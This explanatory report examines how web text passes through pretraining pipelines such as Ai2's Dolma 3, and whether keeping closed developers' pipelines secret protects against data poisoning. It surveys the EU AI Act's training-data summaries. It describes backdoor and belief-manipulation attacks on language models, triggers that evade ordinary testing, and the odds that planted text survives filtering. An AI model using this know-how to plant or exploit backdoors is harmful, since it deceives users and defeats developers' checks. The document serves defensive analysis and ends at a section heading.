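# Secrecy of training-data pipelines as a barrier to pretraining poisoning

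## How web text becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a large language model. The model learns from a body of text, the corpus, by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. A recent corpus contains several trillion tokens, most of them from the open web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore publish text that a future model will learn from, with the aim of changing what that model does.

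Developers differ in how much they disclose about this process. OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor reveal the data and techniques behind them, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026). Some Chinese companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, but give little information on how they built them. Both groups count here as closed developers, because they don't publish their models' training data or full recipe. An open-data model comes with its training data and the tools that processed it. The best-documented example is Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built the latest generation from raw crawl to finished chatbot, and the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3,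 shows in detail what can happen to a web page on the way. A closed developer's pipeline may differ from Ai2's at any step.

### The route of one web page

A gardening club's web page on pruning apple trees might have a menu, a few hundred words of advice, some readers' comments and a standard footer.

The gardening page first has to be in a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, downloads a large sample of the web at intervals and publishes each round as a "dump". Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 dumps, dated from mid-2013 to December 2024, which together hold 252.6 billion documents. That collection holds thirty copies of the page if Common Crawl fetched it in thirty of those rounds, and none if the club's site blocks crawlers or the club wrote the page in 2025. Developers can also run their own crawlers. Ai2 collected 238 million academic PDFs with a crawler that obeys robots.txt (the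 file in which site owners tell crawlers where not to go) and stops at paywalls.

Common Crawl stores web pages as HTML, so the next step is to extract the text. A program called Resiliparse keeps the readable text, such as the advice on a page about pruning, and discards menus and similar page elements. It usually keeps comments too, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* when they ran it on pages with comment sections.

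The next filters remove most documents. Simple rules first discard pages whose addresses match a blocklist and documents that are very short, very long, repetitive or too full of symbols. The length rules removed about 103 billion documents, some 40 per cent of the collection, while the address blocklist removed less than one per cent. A small classifier then drops documents it does not identify as English, and a last set of rules checks for odd sentences. About 38.8 billion documents, or 15 per cent, were left. The whole process cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing, so price would not stop an outsider with the code from repeating it.

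Ai2 then removed duplicates. Other pipelines can do this before filtering, but Ai2 filtered first, partly to save computing. An exact comparison cut the roughly 38.7 billion remaining documents to 12.8 billion. A search for near-copies reduced that to 9.8 billion, keeping the most recently crawled version from each group. Of the thirty copies of the gardening page, one should remain, and if the club changed a few words over the years, it will be the most recently crawled one. A third pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the collection, which removed 14 per cent of the text. The club's footer is probably removed at this point, if the extractor didn't already remove it.

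One classifier assigns each remaining document to one of 24 topics, and another gives it a quality score. Ai2 then ranks documents by quality within each topic and divides every topic into 20 tiers, which makes 480 buckets. The gardening page is therefore ranked mainly against other pages on home and hobbies, and the score it needs depends on how good those pages are. The page may also be put in the wrong topic. On a test set of 20,000 documents, the topic classifier agreed with the reference labels about 76 per cent of the time. In each topic, Ai2 discarded the lowest-scoring 40 per cent and repeated the best material up to seven times, so the quality score affects both whether a page enters the corpus and how often it appears in the training data.

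Mixing determines how much of each source and topic the model trains on. To find good proportions, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends, tested each on benchmark tasks, and fitted a formula that predicts performance from the blend. The chosen mixture has a larger share of science and software than the web does, which slightly disadvantages pages on subjects such as apple trees. The cleaned pool held 9.31 trillion tokens and the final mix 5.93 trillion. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1 per cent of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, code from GitHub 6.9 per cent, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks only 0.04 per cent. Code takes up three times as many tokens in the mix as in the pool, because the mixing procedure repeats it. Someone who had only the pool would not know how it was mixed. The pool's public page, Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, opens with a notice directing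 readers who want Olmo 3's training data to the separate mix.

About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to training, roughly one for every eighty in the original dumps, although the dump total includes duplicates. The basic division of labour predates Dolma 3. *Dolma* (2024), which describes Ai2's first corpus of this name, grouped the work under "filtering" and "mixing" and released a toolkit for both.

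Between filtering and mixing, some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose, then add the rewritten version to the corpus. Dolma 3's pretraining mix contains no such text. Ai2 saves it for "midtraining", a much shorter stage of 100 billion tokens directly after pretraining. About 58 per cent of the midtraining tokens come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, including mathematical web pages reworked by the Qwen3 model and Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions. The gardening page could appear at this stage in its original wording, as part of a high-quality selection of web text. It could also appear as questions and answers, because the mix includes 5 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs that a language model generated from Common Crawl pages for another public dataset, Nemotron-CC.

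Training is the last step. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), went through the full 5.93 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model stopped at 5.5 trillion. Every passage shifts the parameters slightly. Midtraining and some work on long documents follow, and then post-training (also called fine-tuning) uses far smaller sets of chosen examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

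### Poisoning and its aims

Pretraining poisoning means planting text so that it enters a training corpus and changes how the trained model behaves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether such changes last into a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the first Dolma corpus, with poisoned documents making up 0.1 per cent of the data, and then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and harmless. They assumed an attacker who did not know the model's design and could not influence the fine-tuning.

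Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested were backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the model reads a chosen signal, the trigger. One made models repeat private instructions from their prompts, another made them comply with harmful requests, and a third, denial of service, made them answer with gibberish. Denial of service worked best. With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100 per cent of cases even after fine-tuning, and without it they were indistinguishable from clean models. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, because the tester would have to know the trigger. The attack that made models comply with harmful requests did not persist. The poisoned models never learned to hold a coherent conversation when triggered, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this takes more poisoned data.

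Denial of service does not need a trigger if the term is used loosely to mean any planned loss of quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examined this cruder kind of damage by adding gibberish, or French answers to English documents, to the training data of Olmo-style models and measuring how well they then predicted clean text. The models' sensitivity to the poison depended on their size and on how far training had progressed.

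Belief manipulation, the fourth attack, makes a model favour a claim or a party in ordinary use, without a trigger. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained models to prefer one brand of printer over another or to get the relative size of two places wrong, and the bias outlasted fine-tuning. The attack can affect anyone who asks the model about the subject, including people who have no idea that anyone wanted to influence them. Graf and colleagues similarly distinguish attackers who use a model to reach its users from those who want to damage the model itself or the reputation of the company behind it.

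In a corpus the size of the Dolma 3 mix, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent would come to about 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute together. An attacker may need far less. Zhang and colleagues found that denial of service persisted at a rate of 0.001 per cent, and Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the corpus.

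However, this evidence leaves out a large part of what determines how exposed real models are. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data at random positions. An attacker on the open web has to get a page through all the stages that the gardening page went through, and the experiment did not measure the odds of that. Graf and colleagues estimated those odds for text posted in public comment sections, at about 0.13 per cent per attempt for the Dolma 3 pipeline.

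### Fine-tuning data and search results

Pretraining poisoning is easy to confuse with poisoning the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning sets are small and directly shape how the assistant responds, so tampering with them is more potent, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They still consider it less practical, because companies often check these sets by hand and curate them heavily. In fine-tuning, the attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the data. In pretraining, the attacker already has some access because the web is open, but doesn't know what happens to the text afterwards. The two stages overlap somewhat in practice. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains instruction data of the kind used in fine-tuning alongside rewritten Reddit threads, so text by strangers can reach a model well after the main pretraining run.

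The other is to influence the pages a chatbot looks up while it is answering. Many chatbots search the web and give the model the results together with the user's question. A misleading page can distort that answer without having been in any training corpus, but the effect ends once the page's owner corrects it or the search engine drops it. Poisoned pretraining data takes longer to reach users. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's corpus date from December 2024, and Ai2 announced the model on 20 November 2025, almost eleven months later. The effect is also harder to remove, and Graf and colleagues warn that doing so may require training the model again from scratch.

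Pretraining poisoning can be combined with content that a chatbot fetches from the web. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could plant a denial-of-service backdoor during pretraining and later put the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot that fetched them would be unable to use them. The fetched page only sets off behaviour that the model learned in training, so the publisher would still need to get its planted text through the data pipeline.

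### What outsiders do not know

Anyone can look up how Ai2 handled each stage described above. For a closed developer's model, five pieces of information, each about a particular part of the pipeline, are not public.

| Unknown to outsiders | Where it belongs | What Ai2 publishes for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl sources and dates | Crawling | The 104 Common Crawl dumps and the cut-off date of its own PDF crawl |
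| Licensed corpora: text obtained by contract with its owner | Collection, alongside crawling | A list of sources, none of them described as licensed by contract |
| Filters and thresholds | Extraction, removal of duplicates, language and quality filtering | The rules, classifiers and cut-offs, with code |
| Rewriting | Between filtering and mixing, or in a later stage | No rewritten text in the pretraining mix; sources and prompts for midtraining |
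| Data mixture | Mixing | The share of each source and the method for repeating the best documents |

An attacker who does not know the crawl dates may plant text too late for a given model. Without knowing the filters, the attacker cannot easily tell whether planted text would pass, and without knowing the mixture, they can only guess how much weight it would carry if it did. Licensed text would limit an attacker even if the developer published every contract, because outsiders cannot write to the part of the corpus it fills.

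Graf and colleagues assumed in their estimate that the attacker neither knows nor controls which pages end up in the crawl. Such an attacker could still expect some text to get into the corpus. But they could only measure this on a pipeline that Ai2 had already published, and they note that the crawlers and filters of the major AI companies may behave differently. They also leave open how much more an attacker could achieve by studying a published pipeline in detail. How much does not knowing these five things hinder someone trying to plant harmful text in a closed developer's corpus, and how long can developers expect that ignorance to last?

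## When secrecy counts as security

A closed developer might argue that its corpus is safe from poisoning because nobody outside the company knows how the company builds it. The argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders do not know the details of the data pipeline.
2. An attacker needs those details to plant text that reaches the model and changes it.
3. An attacker cannot learn the details, or come close to them, at low cost.
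4. All of this will stay true for as long as the developer relies on it.

Most of the disagreement concerns the last three. Closed developers withhold a great deal, but secrecy protects them little if an attacker can succeed without the withheld information or can practise on a published pipeline that works in much the same way. Engineers use the term "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism, for protection that depends on an attacker not knowing how a system works. The criticism goes back to military ciphers.

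### Secret keys and secret designs

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, which cryptographers still use and call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and the enemy must be able to capture it without doing any harm. The third concerns the key, the short piece of information that sets the cipher for particular messages. Correspondents must be able to remember it without notes and change it whenever they like.

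Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. He used "the secret part" of a system to mean its tables, codebooks and devices, which everyone who wrote in cipher needed at hand. An army could lose them without a traitor, because every engagement put some of them at risk. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. ARCSI, a French association of cipher specialists, quotes his conclusion that the value of a military cipher is inversely proportional to the secrecy it requires.

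Kerckhoffs had in mind systems that many people use for an unlimited time. He thought plenty of ingenious arrangements would do for a few people exchanging letters for a while. A data pipeline lies somewhere between the two cases. Its developer doesn't hand out copies, so fewer people could leak it, but parts of it may stay in use for years. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the opponent already has the design. A developer could keep its pipeline secret and still follow the principle, provided that its defences would hold if the details came out.

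Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it "open design". They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. This last reason has less force here, because a developer distributes its model, or access to it, but keeps the pipeline in-house. The reasons about reviewers and users apply to data pipelines with little change.

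A key is easier to replace than a design. Someone who fears that a password has leaked can choose another in a minute, whereas an army that has lost its codebook must compile a new one and get it to every user. A key must also be hard to guess. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a nearly correct guess is no more useful than a random one. Kerckhoffs told a story about a cipher that failed this test. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official who handled ciphers was away, and an officer read it without the key within a few hours.

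Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but he also warned against relying on it. He thought the advantage was deceptive because correspondents would not manage the changes as planned in the confusion of a long campaign.

### When disclosure helps the defender

The principle is a rule of thumb, and later writers tried to work out when it holds. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, did so for software in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). He assumed that in a large program with many flaws, the rate at which new ones turn up falls roughly in inverse proportion to the testing already done. After *t* hours of testing, it is about *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every hour of searching λ times less productive. The defenders' *t* hours are then worth only *t*/λ, which leaves a failure rate of λ*K*/*t*. But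 the attackers' searching is also λ times less productive, so they find flaws at the original rate of *K*/*t*, and secrecy makes no difference in this ideal case.

Anderson wanted to direct attention to whatever breaks the symmetry between attackers and defenders, and data pipelines break it because the developer's own staff can see everything. Secrecy slows down attackers and outside researchers but not the staff, so its net effect on security depends on how much those researchers would have contributed. Anderson's model also fits poisoning imperfectly, because its attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, whereas a poisoner has to create malicious data and get it past a series of filters.

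In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire judges a disclosure by how much it would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosing troop movements would help attackers a lot and defenders little, so armies keep them secret. Advocates of open-source software assume the opposite, that attackers learn almost nothing from disclosure while defenders learn a good deal. Where disclosure would help both sides, Swire suggests sharing the information only with selected defenders.

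He also explained why hidden defences tend to fail in computing. A hidden defence works best against the first attack and loses value as attacks multiply, as attackers learn from each attempt, and as they share what they learn. An attacker probing software can try thousands of inputs in an afternoon and see the result of each. Defenders can recover some of the value by altering the defence between attacks.

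Poisoners are much worse off, because although they can plant many pages, they first learn whether the attack worked when the developer releases a model. Olmo 3 came out almost eleven months after the newest web pages in its training data. If the released model behaves normally, poisoners still cannot tell whether the crawler missed the page, a filter dropped it, or training on it did not have the intended effect. By Swire's criteria, secrecy should therefore protect pretraining data better than it protects most software. The weak point is communication, because researchers publish pipelines and test them openly, and an attacker can run a published pipeline as often as needed without waiting for a model release.

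### Grades of attacker knowledge

Poisoning studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers, most of them on image classifiers. A white-box attacker knows the target completely, which is not always realistic but gives defenders a worst case to test against. Some black-box attackers can only query the model and study its answers. Others have partial knowledge, so they collect similar data, train a substitute model (a "surrogate") and build an attack against the surrogate, hoping the attack also works on the real model. Most black-box poisoning work has used surrogates.

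For pretraining, an attacker could do the same with a substitute pipeline. Graf and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run the filtering tools that open-data projects release, but does not know what the crawler will fetch and cannot see the developer's training code, data or model. This attacker has somewhere between partial knowledge and none. The published filters are identical to the target's if the target is Olmo 3, but only a guess at them if it is a closed model.

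These grades matter for reading the attack literature. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can rehearse the attack on it. A high success rate in such a paper is weak evidence of how often an attacker who cannot rehearse would succeed.

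Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured how much each kind of ignorance hinders an attacker. FAIL stands for features (which properties of the data the system uses), algorithms (how it learns), instances (which training examples it sees) and leverage (which features the attacker can change). The first three concern the attacker's knowledge. The researchers designed a poisoning attack, gave it to attackers with various handicaps, and compared the success the attackers expected from their surrogate models with their success against the real system. One target was an Android malware detector that used about 545,000 features. The researchers ran 1,717 attacks on it under each condition, each meant to make it pass a particular malicious app as harmless.

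| Attacker's handicap | Success the attacker expected | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Does not know the learning algorithm or its settings | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| Knows a tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| Knows everything, can change about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features weakened the attack the most, and it also made the attackers overconfident. Those who knew a fifth of the features expected to succeed about 26 times as often as they actually did. Such an attacker has no obvious reason to suspect that the surrogate is wrong.

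Secrecy about features was a strong defence for the first target but a weak one for the second, a neural network that classified images. Attackers with full knowledge of the network succeeded in 70 per cent of cases, and the figure stayed above 60 per cent under every restriction on knowledge that Suciu and colleagues tried. Hiding the network's architecture hardly helped.

Neither system closely resembles a language model. The attack had to place its examples near a chosen target in the classifier's feature space, which is why an inaccurate picture of the features could make it fail. Someone who plants a false claim in web text does not need such a precise picture, because the model learns from the text itself. In a data pipeline, the closest counterparts to hidden features are the properties that filters score and the changes that rewriting makes to a document before training. If secrecy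 has as large an effect here as it had in the malware detector, that effect would most likely come from hiding these details.

### Opacity and access

The attacker in the last row of the table knew everything and still did worse, because they lacked the power to change the data. The effect was clearer in another system that Suciu and colleagues attacked, a predictor of corporate data breaches. They gave two attackers full knowledge of it, but the one who could influence fewer of its inputs succeeded in 5 per cent of cases, and the other in 63 per cent.

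In pretraining, the corresponding distinction is between opacity, which is outsiders' lack of knowledge about a pipeline, and lack of access to it. The Dolma 3 corpus has almost no opacity, yet nobody can now add a page to the version that trained Olmo 3, because its web crawls have ended. Attackers also lack access to licensed text, even if they know its source. Conversely, a person who comments on a public website can add text to a page that a crawler may fetch, without knowing anything about the crawler.

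Graf and colleagues' inclusion estimate can be split along these lines. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they simulated planted comments, the text extractor kept 71.9 per cent of them, and the filters passed 5.5 per cent of the remaining documents. Multiplying the three figures gives the 0.13 per cent reported earlier. Site owners determine the first by deciding whether to allow comments, and whoever builds the pipeline determines the other two. The attacker's knowledge affects these figures only if the attacker uses it to act differently.

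Knowing how a pipeline works would sometimes help an attacker. Graf and colleagues also examined automated advertising, which lets anyone pay to appear on other people's pages. They concluded that text in such adverts would not reach a corpus, because the plain text that crawl-based pipelines extract does not include it. An attacker who did not know this would pay for adverts that never reached the corpus. However, this detail is public, and an attacker could find it with ordinary tools.

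The best-known statement about what holds attackers back comes from a closed developer, Anthropic, which published a poisoning study with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant a reliable backdoor in any of them, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for more harmful behaviour or much larger models.

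Anthropic argued that publishing its finding on how many documents poisoning requires would not mainly help attackers, because the number of documents had never been their main difficulty. Their main difficulty was "the actual process of accessing the specific data they can control" for inclusion in the training set. Anthropic added that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer. It also considered poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the text before the developer inspects it.

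This is a considered judgement from people who build such pipelines, but the study did not test it, because the researchers, like Zhang and colleagues, put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. Anthropic's wording also covers two obstacles. An attacker may be unable to write to the pages a developer uses, or may be able to write to many pages without knowing which ones the developer will use. Secrecy does not contribute to the first obstacle, so if that is the main one, a developer could publish its crawl list with little loss of security.

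Writing to the web is easy, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses, but getting a particular piece of writing into a particular corpus is harder. The second premise of the case for secrecy concerns how much of that difficulty comes from opacity.

### Which unknowns behave like keys

Most of the five unknowns about a closed pipeline are closer to designs than to keys in Kerckhoffs's sense. If they were keys, a developer could replace them after a leak, and the fourth premise would be fairly safe.

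Crawl dates are the closest thing to a key, since a developer can easily choose a new cut-off for every model. But developers want recent text, so an outsider can guess that the cut-off falls some months before training. The choice of sources is part of the design and harder to change. A company that has built its own crawler will not replace it just because someone has found out which sites it visits, and any broad crawl will include many of the same popular sites.

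The data mixture would make a poor secret key, even though it consists of only a few numbers. Ai2 chose its mixture because it gave the best results, and a developer who moved far from such a mixture to surprise attackers would end up with a worse model. Small random changes would do the model little harm, but they would also do little to reduce an attacker's chances.

Rewriting belongs partly to both categories. A developer can easily change the instructions to the rewriting model, but then has to pay for the computing to rewrite the text again, and the decision to rewrite at all affects the entire corpus. Licensed text belongs in neither category because it is protected by attackers' lack of access, which a leak would not change.

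A filter's rules and the classifier that scores documents are a design that takes a long time to develop, but its threshold is a single number that could serve as a key. Suppose a developer drew the threshold at random for each training run and kept it secret. Instead of always discarding the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of each topic, as Ai2 does, it might discard a share drawn uniformly from between 30 and 50 per cent.

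The draw would resemble a key in that knowing the last run's threshold would not reveal the next one. But it would determine whether a page survives for only a fifth of the documents. A page in the top half of its topic would always survive, and a page in the bottom 30 per cent never would. A page that scores better than 45 per cent of its topic would survive three draws out of four. Guessing a cipher key means finding one exact value, whereas a page only has to score above the threshold.

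Keeping the threshold secret would offer more protection if it could vary over a wider range. If the discarded share could be anything from 10 to 90 per cent, even a page that scored better than 60 per cent of pages on its topic would fail more than a third of the time. But the developer would throw away most of its good text on some runs and train on a great deal of poor text on others. A quality filter is meant to improve the model, which limits how unpredictable the threshold can be.

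A random threshold is therefore a weak key, and the filter still depends on keeping its design secret. After a leak, the developer could quickly draw a new threshold, but replacing the classifier would take substantial work. If the attacker had a copy of the classifier, or of something similar, the new threshold would matter only for pages that score near the cut-off.

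## What closed developers publish and withhold about their data

The first premise of the argument for secrecy is that outsiders do not know the details of a closed developer's pipeline. This is the easiest premise to check, because closed developers publish some documents about their data, and European law has required them to publish more since August 2025. The companies name some sources and give rough collection dates, but reveal very little about how they filter, rewrite or mix text.

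### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Leading commercial developers used to disclose more about their training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, included a table of the datasets in the training mixture.

| Dataset | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training mix | Average passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
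| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI deliberately sampled the datasets out of proportion to their size. WebText2, a collection of web pages that OpenAI gathered by following links, held less than 4 per cent of the tokens but made up 22 per cent of the training mix. A passage in it therefore counted between six and seven times as much as a passage in the filtered Common Crawl data. OpenAI also explained in an appendix how it had processed Common Crawl, but it described the two book collections only as "internet-based" and did not identify them.

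Three years later, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed only that it had pretrained the model on publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies. It withheld how the dataset was built and the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It did not explain these safety implications. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, which resembles Swire's suggestion of sharing sensitive information only with selected defenders.

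### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions have scored developers' openness every year since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them against a list of indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford (2025). AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* reports overall scores of 46 for Anthropic, 41 for Google and 35 for OpenAI.

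Those totals also cover things like risk controls and economic impact, so they are a poor guide to what a company discloses about its pipeline. The index has two groups of data indicators, one for how companies acquire data and one for the data's properties. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies tended to score poorly on both, as they had on data in the two earlier editions. IBM, which scored 95 overall, was the only company that gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data.

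A developer can earn a point on the index without disclosing much. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows that Google earned the point for web crawling by naming its crawlers and explaining how site owners can opt out. It did not have to reveal which sites it had crawled or when.

The scores also predate much of what companies now publish. The researchers assessed OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and released the results in December 2025, when none of the three companies had published a data summary under the EU's AI Act.

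### What the EU asks for

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The summary must cover all stages of training. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before then. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

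The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must use. They must name each public dataset that supplied more than 3 per cent of the material they took from public datasets in a given medium, such as text or images. For their own crawling, they must give the crawler's name, the period of collection, the types of site and the top 10 per cent of domains, ranked by how much content they scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

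Outsiders would learn less from the domain rule than it seems, because it covers only data that a company crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that used it must name it, and a developer that used only part of it must also describe in general terms how it selected that part.

The Commission's wording also leaves developers room for interpretation. The notice describes a summary of the top domains "in a summarised narrative form", while the form tells companies to list the top 10 per cent and suggests a downloadable file. The Commission's *General FAQ* also refers to a list. The largest developers have described categories, and a company that wanted to avoid naming sites could cite the notice to justify doing the same.

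The Commission deliberately left other details out of the form. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their sources, and they report the total amount of text only by choosing one of three bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries on his personal website, points out that this band now includes both Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. For licensed data, companies only have to state whether they have agreements with rights holders and what kinds of content those agreements cover.

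Developers have to disclose almost nothing about their filters. The form has a section on removing illegal content, but the Commission states that this does not cover selecting data to make a model more capable, which is the main purpose of a quality filter. It is less clear whether developers must report using AI to rewrite data. They must report training directly on another AI model's output, but not using AI to "clean or enrich" data, and a company that has a language model turn web pages into tidier prose could argue that this is cleaning. The Commission says these limits are needed to protect trade secrets, including the precise way companies curate their data.

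### Who has published a summary

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for developers' public summaries of training content until 20 January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, including Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and a similar but much less detailed document from Microsoft.

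Most of the big companies published summaries of their training content shortly before enforcement began. Google's is dated 2 July 2026, and an Anthropic summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* is dated 29 July, and its summary for GPT-5.2, by then an old model, is dated 30 July.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers named Common Crawl without stating which versions they had used, so outsiders could not look up which pages were in the training data.

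The tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft have published some, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax. The lab could not find summaries for 46 other models that it believes need one. These include several Granite 4 models from IBM, which ranks at the top of the transparency index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna.

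The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 received C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. Two small European developers, Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, received the best grades. The grades measure only how well a company completed the Commission's form, not how much outsiders can learn about its pipeline. Bria AI, for example, earned B+ and A for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires little disclosure.

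The companies may still have to disclose more. In late August, the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is the fullest of the three accounts and is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. OpenAI names Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earliest pages must come from someone else's crawl. OpenAI collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, but does not specify what kind of data this was or at which stage of training it was used.

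Even the May date is only about four months before release, compared with almost eleven months for Olmo 3. If OpenAI used the latest pages in pretraining, a poisoner might therefore learn the result of an attempt sooner than Olmo 3's schedule suggests. OpenAI published the date after the crawl had ended, so it would not help anyone plant text in Astra's training data. But outsiders could learn from summaries for successive models how long the company usually leaves between crawling and release.

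OpenAI is vaguer about the rest, giving categories such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services instead of a list of domains. It says it filters for quality and safety and removes duplicates, but gives no scores or cut-offs. It names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data and says specialised internal and third-party models supplied more, partly to fill gaps in subjects and languages where text is scarce. It does not say whether any of the synthetic data is rewritten web text.

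Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026, the month of the model's release. The company confirms that it licenses text and images but names no partner. It also used "acquired physical texts", which an outsider could not have altered through the web. The summary describes only in general terms the sites Anthropic crawled and the models that produced its synthetic data. It mentions filtering only for illegal content.

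Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers models from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in one document. Where the form asks for the names of large public datasets, Google refers to data from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It describes the domains it crawled in almost the same words. The data cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro is January 2025, ten months before the model's release, but Google says it may update models after that date. It produced synthetic data with Gemini 3 models and may also have used internal ones.

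The documents that companies publish alongside their models add little. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality "to mitigate risks and improve training data reliability". This confirms that a quality filter exists, which an outsider would have guessed. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the European think tank Open Future compared the data passages published with GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's models with the Commission's form and found that they fell far short of the detail the form requires.

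### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

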